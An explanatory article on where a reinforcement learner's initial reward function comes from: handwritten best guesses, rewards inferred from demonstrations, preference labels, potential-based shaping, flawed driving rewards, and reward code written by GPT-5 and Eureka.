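# Where a reinforcement learner's first reward function comes from: written best guesses and rewards recovered from demonstrations

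## What is a prior reward, and why supply one before training?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Someone has to supply the function that computes this signal. A prior reward is a reward function that the designer already has when training starts. A person or a language model may have written it as a best guess at the task, or an algorithm may have inferred it from recordings of someone doing the task well. It is rarely quite right, and how much harm its errors do depends on where it came from and whether the learner treats it as final or as a starting point.

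### A robot arm and a box

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a box across a table to a target position. The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (joint angles, speeds, the position of the box), a set of actions (small movements of the gripper), a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the path by which the arm got there makes no difference. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted:

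$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

In the box task, the reward was −1 for each step that left the box off its target and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much future rewards count, was 0.98, so a penalty fifty steps away counted about 36% as much as the same penalty now. If the box is off its target for ten steps and then stays on it, the return is about −9.1. If it is off for twenty steps, the return is about −16.6, and if it never reaches the target, the return approaches −50.

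Suppose there is also a mug on the table. The designer would like the box on its target and the mug still upright, and would rather the gripper didn't scrape the tabletop on the way. The true reward is the reward function that scores behaviour as the designer wants it scored, mug included. Usually nobody has it in written form; it exists only implicitly, in the verdicts the designer would give on seeing one run or another. A proxy reward is any reward that the learner optimises in its place, whatever its source. The −1/0 reward is itself a proxy as soon as the mug matters, because it has no term for mugs. (Usage varies, and some authors keep "proxy reward" for handwritten functions only.)

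Measuring how far a proxy falls short of the true reward is difficult when the true reward is only implicit. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by working in simulation, where they declare one written reward to be the true one, hide it from the learner, and use it to score the learned policy. This gives clear measurements, but it also means that the "true" reward in most experiments is an explicit formula written by a benchmark designer.

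### Where prior rewards come from

The name "prior reward" comes from work on robots. *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Nabail and Rhinehart, 2025) uses it for a reward term available before training, such as a user's "best guess" or a reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning. A revised version, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), adds rewards written by a language model to these examples.

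A handwritten best guess is often a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = \sum_i w_i \phi_i(s,a)$, where each feature $\phi_i$ measures something about the situation and the designer picks each weight $w_i$. For moving an object with a robot arm, Cao and colleagues used a reward that subtracts both the distance from the gripper to the object and the distance from the object to the goal. In their toy example, a car gets −1 for coming within 0.1 of an obstacle, 10 for getting within 0.5 of the goal, and 0 otherwise. The designer presumably also wants the car to pass the obstacles at a safe speed and to choose a path on which it doesn't have to keep slowing down. These preferences are much harder to put into a formula, since they depend on the engine, the shape of the obstacles and where the goal lies among them. To get a best guess from a language model instead, the researchers asked OpenAI's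 GPT-5 to write the reward as program code.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour instead. An algorithm observes demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them, given some model of how the demonstrator chooses. A reward found this way is called a recovered reward. Nobody has to write it down, but the method requires a model of the demonstrator. IRL ordinarily assumes that the human acts approximately optimally, and Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that this assumption is a poor fit for a person who is still learning the task.

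### One reward, or a distribution over rewards

The word "prior" has a second meaning in this literature that is easy to confuse with the first. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes how likely each hypothesis is before the data come in. A prior over rewards assigns a probability $p(r)$ to every reward function the designer might have in mind. Bayes' rule then combines this prior with data $D$ to give a posterior, $p(r \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r)\,p(r)$.

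A prior reward is a single function that returns one number for any state and action, with no indication of how reliable that number is. In the mug example, a best guess that omits mugs assigns 0 to toppling one. A distribution over rewards might instead put probability 0.6 on a reward that gives 0 for a toppled mug and 0.4 on one that gives −20. The average is −8, but the spread is more useful, because a learner can use it to detect that the reward for toppling mugs is uncertain, and then avoid them or ask.

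The two notions do meet. Cao and colleagues motivate their method by taking a Gaussian distribution over rewards, $p(r) = \mathcal{N}(r;\, r^0, \sigma^2)$, with the prior reward $r^0$ at its centre. The best reward given the data is then the one that maximises

$$\log p(D \mid r) \;-\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,(r - r^0)^2$$

so $\sigma$ expresses how far to trust the guess. With a small $\sigma$ the learned reward stays close to $r^0$, and with a large one the data decide. The method keeps only the most probable reward, though, and so it ends up with a single function again and discards the spread.

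### Why supply one at all?

Rewarding only success avoids the need to guess a reward, but a learner that never succeeds by accident then gets the same signal whatever it does. Andrychowicz and colleagues show this with a string of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the string matches a target. DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates returns with a neural network, could solve the puzzle only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible strings. Beyond 40 bits there are more than a trillion strings, and a standard learner will in practice never see any reward but −1. Encouraging the agent to explore more doesn't help, because the space is too big. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds reward for intermediate behaviour. In this puzzle, a penalty for each wrong bit is enough.

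DDPG, a comparable algorithm for continuous movements, had the same problem with the robot arm. It solved none of the three tasks (pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing objects) when the reward signal indicated only whether it had succeeded.

A sparse success signal is a good reason to want guidance, but a crude guess can guide badly. The same researchers also tried a range of simple shaped rewards on the arm, based on the distance between object and target, and every one failed on all three tasks. They suggest this happened because the shaped reward differs a good deal from the success condition and also punishes a clumsy arm for moving the box the wrong way. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. The arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly when the researchers kept the sparse reward and had the algorithm store each attempt a second time, as if the place where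 the box ended up had been the target. For tasks that consist of reaching a stated goal, this method is an alternative that needs no guess.

The other way to do without a prior reward is to ask people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A person can give this answer, called a preference label, without being able to write the reward or perform the task. For example, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 such comparisons, in under an hour.

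Turning labels into a reward takes a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $R(A)$ be the sum of the learned rewards $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ over the steps of clip $A$. The model takes the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ to be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose the current reward estimate gives the three steps of clip $A$ the values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and those of clip $B$ the values 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so the predicted probability that the person picks $A$ is $4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65)$, or about 0.73. Training lowers the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. If the person picks $A$, the loss is 0.31 and the estimate shifts only a little. If the person picks $B$, the loss is 1.31 and training makes a larger correction,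 raising the rewards along $B$ and lowering those along $A$.

The formula uses only the difference between the totals. Adding 10 to the reward at every step of both clips leaves the prediction at 0.73, so comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the absolute level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. They also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95. The formula is still in general use. *UBP2* (2026), a method for making better use of a limited number of comparisons, fits its reward the same way.

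Labels don't necessarily cost much money. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task or game took between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. They put 5,000 labels at about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Having a person score every moment of the thousands of hours of play that such an agent needs would cost far more, and they call it prohibitively expensive.

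The main drawback is that a person has to keep answering comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes, and has to start over for each new task. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the task; on Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score. Experiments also use far more comparisons than people will sit through. In their main simulated arm experiments, Cao and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 comparisons per run, answered by a script that read the hidden true reward. When five volunteers answered instead, on a window-opening task, the budget was 400.

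A prior reward can reduce the number of labels needed by giving the agent something to pursue before the first answers arrive. Cao and colleagues add that it makes the early questions easier, since a clip of an arm heading for the box is easier to judge than one of an arm flailing. This is plausible, but they did not measure it separately.

### Three things to do with a prior reward

The simplest way to use a prior reward is to optimise it as it stands. The prior reward then serves as the proxy, and nothing corrects its omissions. The resulting regret is the true return lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one. On two simulated tasks, unlocking a door and pressing a button, learners that had only a prior reward never exceeded a 60% success rate.

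A designer can also correct a prior reward with later feedback. In a residual reward model, the learner keeps the prior reward $r^0$ fixed and adds a learned correction, $\hat r = r^0 + r'$, fitted to preference labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. An older approach represents the recovered reward as a neural network and continues training that network on the labels. In both cases, the labels are needed only to correct errors in the initial guess, not to specify the whole task.

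The last option is to treat the prior reward as evidence about the true one. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a written reward is an observation of what the designer wants, made with particular situations in mind, and that a robot should infer from it a distribution over true rewards. Of the three options, only this one allows the learner to be less certain about the true reward than the written one would suggest.

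### What it means to point toward the true task

People who defend a prior reward tend to say that it "points in the right direction." This can mean at least three things, which require different degrees of agreement with the true reward. Here, $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $r^*$ is the true reward.

The weakest claim is that the prior reward gives *useful early guidance*, meaning that a learner that starts with $r^0$ finds policies with a high $J_{r^*}$ sooner than it otherwise would. One of the rewards in the residual experiments is just the negative distance from the gripper to the box. An arm that fully optimises this reward hovers at the box forever, because the reward doesn't include the target. But the reward is fine as a start, because an arm that has found the box is far better placed to learn pushing than one that waves about in the air.

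A stronger claim is that $r^0$ has *the same best policy here*, meaning that any policy that maximises $J_{r^0}$ in the training environment also maximises $J_{r^*}$ there. A designer in effect checks this by training the agent and being satisfied with how it behaves.

The most demanding condition is that $r^0$ *ranks policies correctly in other environments too*. This means that $J_{r^0}(\pi) > J_{r^0}(\pi')$ exactly when $J_{r^*}(\pi) > J_{r^*}(\pi')$, for every pair of policies and every environment the agent may meet. The values needn't match, since doubling every reward, for example, changes no ranking.

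In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a reward function works in training but fails in a new environment. Alice, an engineer, writes a reward for a navigation robot that should reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She considers only grass and dirt. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each dirt cell scores −1 and each grass cell −4. In the training yard, the robot can cross four cells of grass, for −16, or go round on eight cells of dirt, for −8, so it goes round, as Alice wants. In another yard, the short way is four cells of lava. Her reward has no weight for lava, so the short way scores 0, the detour still scores −8, and the robot drives into the lava. A true reward with −100 per lava cell would have scored that route −400. The two reward functions give the same scores everywhere in the training yard, so Alice could not have learned which one she had written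 by watching the robot there.

However, these tests can't be ordered so that passing one guarantees passing all those before it. Suppose the designer cares only about getting the box to its target. The −1/0 reward is then the true reward, so it ranks every policy correctly in every environment, but DDPG could learn nothing from it because it offers no early guidance. A reward equal to minus the squared distance between box and target is a less extreme example. A policy that maximised it would bring the box to the target and leave it there, but the learners never found that policy.

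Which test matters depends on how the reward will be used. A designer who keeps labelling needs only early guidance from it, provided the labels cover the places where the guess is wrong. Someone who optimises the reward as it stands needs its best policy to match the intended one. If the robot will leave the yard, they also need the ranking to hold in places nobody has checked yet.

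## How do people write a best-guess reward, and where does it go wrong?

### Features and weights

CARLA is a traffic simulator in which researchers train driving software. The team that built it also trained an agent there, with a reward that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write out in full:

$$r = \Delta d + 0.05\,\Delta v - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o) - 0.00002\,\Delta c$$

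Here $\Delta d$ is the progress along the route since the last step, in metres, and $\Delta v$ is the change in speed, in km/h. $\Delta c$ is the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\Delta s$ and $\Delta o$ are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the sidewalk and the other lane.

This is a weighted sum of features, the usual form of a best guess, and the weights determine how much of one thing makes up for how much of another. Putting the whole car on the sidewalk costs as much as two metres of progress earn. Wrecking the car completely costs 0.00002, which the car earns in a fiftieth of a millimetre. (A collision also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever progress it could still have made.)

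*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives several reasons for writing a reward as a weighted sum of features. The sum is easy to read, several useful algorithms depend on it, and a designer can put any complicated relationship into the features. But a sum always allows trade-offs. If success means reaching the destination and not hitting anything, then no amount of progress should make up for a collision, and a plain sum of progress and collisions can't express this. The designer would have to add a feature that is 1 only when both conditions hold.

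That feature would make the reward sparse, meaning that it stays the same at almost every step and changes only when the outcome does. A dense reward, like CARLA's, changes at most steps, so the learner gets useful feedback right away. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook advises designers to reward what they want achieved and let the agent work out how to achieve it. A sparse reward follows this advice more closely, but as the box task showed, a learner may learn nothing from it.

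In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. For the first version, 15 had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 had reused a reward someone else had written, and 10 had started from a performance objective (they could give several answers). Six had used IRL or another method based on demonstrations, so the two sources of prior rewards overlap in practice. Then 22 of the 24 refined the reward by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at what it did, changed the reward and trained again. Seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole in the reward, a form of reward hacking, and had changed the reward to close it.

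### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Fifteen of the 24 had also shaped their reward, and shaping can change which policy is best. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example. A bicycle has to travel along a row of four positions and then into a goal. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives 1 overall. The bicycle can always raise its return by going back and forth once more before it finishes, so finishing is never optimal.

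This happened in a real experiment. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent at first earned reward for heading toward the goal and lost nothing for heading away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

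Ng, Harada and Russell found a general remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which should be higher for states that are closer to success. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

so the agent gains when it climbs to a higher potential and pays when it comes back down. In the bicycle example, let the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still gets its bonus of 3, but a move back now costs an extra 3. Going forward and back changes the return by −2, exactly as it did before any shaping.

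To see why this works in general, add up the shaping rewards along a run, with discounting:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels against the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that comes from the second, the $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ cancels against the third, and so on. After $T$ steps only the two ends are left:

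$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In a long run with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run starts. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. If the task has an end state, the designer sets its potential to 0 so that the first term disappears there too.

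In Klassen's bicycle example, the goal has a potential of 9, which breaks this last rule. This does no harm without discounting, because every completed ride gains the same 9. Riding straight to the goal from the first position returns 97 without shaping and 106 with it. Going back and forth once on the way returns 95 without shaping and 104 with it.

The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment with the same states. Relative to the reward it supplements, potential-based shaping therefore passes the most demanding test for a prior reward, which is to rank policies correctly in other environments too. But it can't repair that underlying reward, so if the mug was missing from the original reward, it is still missing after shaping.

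Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners that each keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. One receives the shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its Q-values. Given the same experience, both make identical updates, and for nearly all common ways of choosing actions they also behave identically. So a potential is in effect a first estimate of how good each state is, which the learner then corrects from experience.

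A bad potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can slow learning greatly. If the estimates start out too low, a learner may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem before it first reaches the goal. The best potential is the return that the best policy gets from each state, but a designer who knew that would have little need for training, so in practice the designer has to estimate it. For example, on a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time, a reasonable guess is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

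A guess like this is much harder to make for a simulated city or a robot with many joints. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* finds that the method barely speeds up learning on a humanoid robot compared with ordinary shaping, but its results depend much less on how the designer scales the reward terms.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Potential-based shaping is safe, but most designers adjust their rewards by hand. Booth and colleagues tested how well hand adjustment works with a simple task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent has 200 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. Drinking at the water removes thirst, but thirst has a 10% chance of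 returning on each later step.

The reward is a list of four numbers, which apply, in order, to being: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither. The true reward is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives 1 for each step without hunger. Any other list is a best guess that may or may not lead to the same behaviour.

The researchers first ran an experiment without people. They trained agents with each of 5,196 such lists and ranked the lists by how much the agents ate over all of training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the lists again. The list [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] did well with a discount factor of 0.8, where agents spent an average total of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total was between 5,000 and 20,000.

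The rankings as a whole hardly agreed either. Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of agreement, is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and near 0 if they are unrelated. For all the changes to the discount factor and the learning rate, $\tau$ was between 0.04 and 0.12. With 107 expert-written lists and four algorithms, it was between −0.08 and 0.13 in five of the six comparisons.

Booth and colleagues call it overfitting when a reward function suits one algorithm and choice of settings but fails with another. Their score is a total over training, so it penalises rewards that lead to slow learning as well as those that lead to the wrong behaviour. Changing the discount factor also changes which policy is best for a given list, which probably explains some of the collapses. Even with these caveats, a designer who copies a reward from a publication, as 15 of the 24 surveyed practitioners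 had done, may find that it fails with a different algorithm.

In the second experiment, 30 people each spent an hour on the same task. They came from four US research universities, and 17 were PhD students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. All had either taken a thorough course in reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They could watch their agents and see a graph of the true score. Shaping was unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from the true reward, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward.

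To check the submitted rewards, the researchers computed the best policy for each one directly, which removes any effect of the learning algorithm. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 did, so the other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task. The program picked new corners each time a participant trained a new agent, but people tried only about four rewards on average. As in the example of Alice and the lava, many may never have seen the layout in which their reward failed.

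Booth and colleagues also report overfitting by 15 (68%) of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. The criterion is fairly easy to meet, because a participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had discarded did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. But some of the differences were huge. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

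So many experts failed with only four numbers to choose because most of them rated each state by how good it is to be in. They had to think aloud as they worked, and 83% reasoned in roughly the same way: being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1; being both is worst, so it gets −1; the rest goes somewhere in between. But the algorithm adds up rewards over time, and the agent may collect more by staying in a mediocre state forever than by working for a good one.

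One participant who reasoned like this submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. When food and water are nine steps apart, as in the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though the reward looks sensible as a ranking of states. If the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns about 0.3 per step. If it goes to eat and doesn't get thirsty on the way, it walks nine steps at 0.3, eats for about ten steps at 1 until it gets thirsty, and walks back for nine steps at −1. That makes 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. On about 61% of trips, it gets thirsty before it reaches the food. With the true reward, drinking earns 0, so the problem doesn't arise.

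Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them noted that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave that state 0.5.

The study used one gridworld and hour-long sessions, and most participants were students. Professionals with weeks to work would presumably notice an agent that never eats. But few real tasks let designers specify the reward with only four numbers and see the true score on a graph.

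### Rewards that score a crash above staying parked

Professional designs don't look much better. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten in detail. They found shaping in 13 of the 19. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, to steer straight, to overtake, or not to change lanes. These are often good ideas, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the ten publications examined in detail used shaping, and none of those eight explicitly separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged.

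Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could estimate returns for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return.

Suppose a car earns +1 for every metre of progress and −100 for a crash. If it crashes after 500 metres, its return is 500 − 100 = +400, which is higher than the return of 0 it gets for staying parked. The penalty is 100 times the reward for one metre, but the car receives that reward 500 times. As in Hungry Thirsty, the mistake is to compare the penalty with a single reward instead of the total.

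Raising the penalty to 600 fixes the order, since the crash now returns −100. It doesn't yet make the reward reasonable. Suppose a complete trip is 1,000 metres long and returns +1,000. One success then makes up for ten crashes, so the reward still favours driving over parking for a car that completes only one trip in ten. To find the break-even point, Knox and colleagues look for the probability of success $p$ at which driving and parking are equally good:

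$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

Here this gives $p = 1/11$, or one success for every ten crashes. The car covers 1,000 metres on the successful trip and 500 metres before each crash, for a total of 6,000 metres, or 600 metres per crash. This equals the penalty because driving earns +1 per metre and parking earns 0. With those rewards, the penalty has to equal the number of metres the designer wants the car to drive between crashes. Someone who would accept one crash per 100,000 km needs a penalty of 100 million.

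None of the nine published rewards came anywhere near an acceptable figure. The strictest would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where this standard isn't fair.)

Low crash penalties have a practical purpose. A beginner crashes all the time, and if the penalty is very high, the learner may learn never to move, because staying still earns a better score than crashing. Knox and colleagues accept this but think the remedy belongs in the training, not in the definition of the task. A designer could start with a better initial policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

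From this review they derive eight checks for a reward function:

1. Does it reward a way of doing the task rather than the outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same?
2. Does it ever score one run above another when people agree that the other is better?
3. Does it favour a gamble that people would refuse?
4. Do trained agents show a pattern of bad behaviour that the reward pays for?
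5. Does it leave out an outcome that matters?
6. Do two terms measure the same outcome, such as a penalty for collisions and another for repair costs?
7. Did the designer tune it by trial and error to make an agent perform better?
8. Does the published description omit the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a run?

A yes to any of the first four means that something is wrong with the reward, while a yes to any of the others is only a warning. On the seventh, the designers of eight of the driving rewards told the researchers how they had worked, and all of them had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept some kinds of tuning. A designer may change the reward after watching an agent and realising that the reward doesn't describe what they want, or tune a shaping term that they keep separate from the true reward. Booth and colleagues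 similarly advise writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once to help the algorithm learn.

### The case for writing it down, and tools that help

Knox and colleagues could find most of these flaws with simple arithmetic because the designers had written their rewards down. Anyone who reads CARLA's formula can see that the weight on damage is tiny, and can change it without changing the others. A designer can also imagine two runs and compare their returns before training anything. If the reward is a neural network with millions of weights, a designer can still compare returns but can't find flaws by reading the weights. Knox and colleagues add that there is no obvious way to judge a learned reward without already knowing the true one.

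Written rewards also need no demonstrations, which helps when nobody can perform the task or when recording someone would be dangerous. A person can also write down a concern that hardly ever shows up in good behaviour. For example, careful drivers provide very few examples of crashes, but a designer can penalise crashes with one line in the reward.

But being able to read a reward helps only if the designer works out what it adds up to, and most of the 30 experts didn't. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that does part of this work. Someone who knows the task compares pairs of runs and picks the better one in each. The tool then computes each run's return under the designer's current reward and scores how well the returns agree with those choices, from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on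 which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. Agreement on 12 of 15 pairs, for example, gives (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. In effect, this automates the second of the eight checks.

Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees used it on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. The researchers provided the reward's eight features, and the participants had to find the weights. All eleven saw the returns for each pair of runs, and six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained with these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The participants who saw the score also reported about 30% less mental workload.

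With groups this small, one or two people can change the averages a great deal, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The result just reaches statistical significance ($p = 0.042$ on a one-sided test). An earlier study of the same score, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), also had 11 participants, who only chose between finished rewards for Hungry Thirsty. So the result is encouraging but not yet solid. The score didn't save much work either, since participants who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others.

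Shi and Knox want to replace the adjusting with a fixed procedure that starts before the designer has chosen any features. The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters. For example, "avoid traffic" matters because it saves time, and "avoid tolls" because it saves money. The designer then uses measurable outcomes as features, such as the trip's duration in seconds and its cost in dollars. This directly addresses the shaping that Knox and colleagues found in the driving papers, because a designer who asked why "stay in the middle of the lane" matters would drop it. If some outcomes cause others, an algorithm picks the lowest-cost set that still covers everything.

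The weights come from questions about invented trips. If a person would pay $5 to save ten minutes, a minute is worth more than 50 cents to them. If they wouldn't pay $10, it is worth less than a dollar, and the next question might be whether they would pay $7.50. Each answer rules out a large part of the remaining possibilities. The geometry is more complicated with more features, but the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and estimating the weights more precisely takes few extra questions.

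The person compares whole outcomes and never has to choose a number for a single state, the step where the Hungry Thirsty experts went wrong. But the procedure treats every answer as final, so a careless early answer can permanently rule out the right weights. It also can't find weights for an outcome that nobody listed.

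## What changes when a language model writes the best guess?

A language model can choose features and weights in a single reply. The prompt usually contains a short description of the task and the simulator's code, and the reply is a function that takes the current situation and returns a number. The code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as heights, speeds and distances. If the simulator already includes a reward, the designer removes it from the prompt so that the model can't copy it.

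In one-shot generation, the designer uses the function as the language model wrote it, perhaps after discarding versions that crash. In a search, a program trains an agent on the function, measures how well the agent does, and sends the results back to the language model with a request for a better version. This automates the trial and error by which most people design rewards. A search takes far more computing time than one-shot generation, because every candidate needs its own training run. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, put the time for robots and similar systems at hours per candidate and hundreds of hours for a full search.

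### GPT-5 and the walker

Cao and colleagues did not revise the GPT-5 rewards in the residual experiments. One was for Walker-walk, a standard task in which a simulated two-legged figure must walk at 1 m/s with its torso upright. They gave GPT-5 the task's source file, without the benchmark's own reward, and asked it to design one. They sampled five replies and kept the one that ran best as code.

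Let $v$ be the forward speed in m/s, $h$ the height of the torso in metres, and $u$ a measure of how upright the torso is, from 1 (upright) to −1 (upside down). GPT-5's reward was

$$r = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v-1}{0.25}\right)^2} + 0.5\cdot\frac{1+u}{2} + 0.5\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{h-1.2}{0.2}\right)^2}$$

The two exponentials are bell curves that peak at 1 when the speed is exactly 1 m/s and the height is 1.2 m. The maximum is therefore 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

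The benchmark's reward uses the same three quantities, but it multiplies posture by speed:

$$r^* = P\cdot\frac{5\,\min(\max(v,0),\,1)+1}{6}$$

Here $P$ is a posture score, three quarters of it for height and one quarter for uprightness. It equals 1 when the torso is upright and at least 1.2 m high. The maximum of $r^*$ is 1. The formulas give these scores, as shares of each maximum:

| Behaviour | GPT-5's reward | Benchmark's reward |
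|---|---|---|
| Standing still, upright | 50% | 17% |
| Walking upright at 0.25 m/s | 51% | 38% |
| Walking upright at 1 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| Walking upright at 1.5 m/s | 57% | 100% |
| Lying flat and sliding at 1 m/s | 63% | 13% |

In a sum, each term counts separately, so perfect posture adds half the maximum reward whether or not the walker moves. In the product, standing still multiplies the posture score by 1/6. The sum has the same flaw when the walker moves with bad posture. If the walker found a way to slide on its belly at the right speed, GPT-5's reward would be higher for that than for standing.

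The penalty for speed is a separate mistake. The source file sets a walking-speed constant to 1, which the benchmark uses as a minimum. GPT-5 used it as an exact target, so its speed term falls from 1 at 1 m/s to 0.14 at 1.5 m/s.

Walking upright at 1 m/s gets the top score under both rewards, so GPT-5's guess has nearly the same best policy as the benchmark, but it is much worse at guiding early learning. Suppose a walker that has learned to stand tries a first slow step at 0.25 m/s, leaning forward by about 26 degrees with its torso still at the right height. The speed term rises by 0.011, but the uprightness term falls by 0.025, so the attempt lowers its reward. Under the benchmark's reward, the same attempt raises the score from 0.17 to 0.37. Cao and colleagues saw slower learning with GPT-5's reward than with a simple penalty for not being upright, and they attribute the difference to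 this pull toward standing still.

### Eureka and its successors

Search with a language model became prominent with *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-4 write 16 reward functions at a time and trained an agent on each. GPT-4 then received the code of the best one, along with a summary of how the task score and each term of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. *Eureka* ran this for five rounds and repeated the whole process five times, for up to 400 reward functions per task. The summary of individual terms helped GPT-4 improve the reward functions. Without it, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

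They tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. In their breakdown, Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. That total, 24 of 29, is also 83%, so the reported figure appears to count ties as wins.

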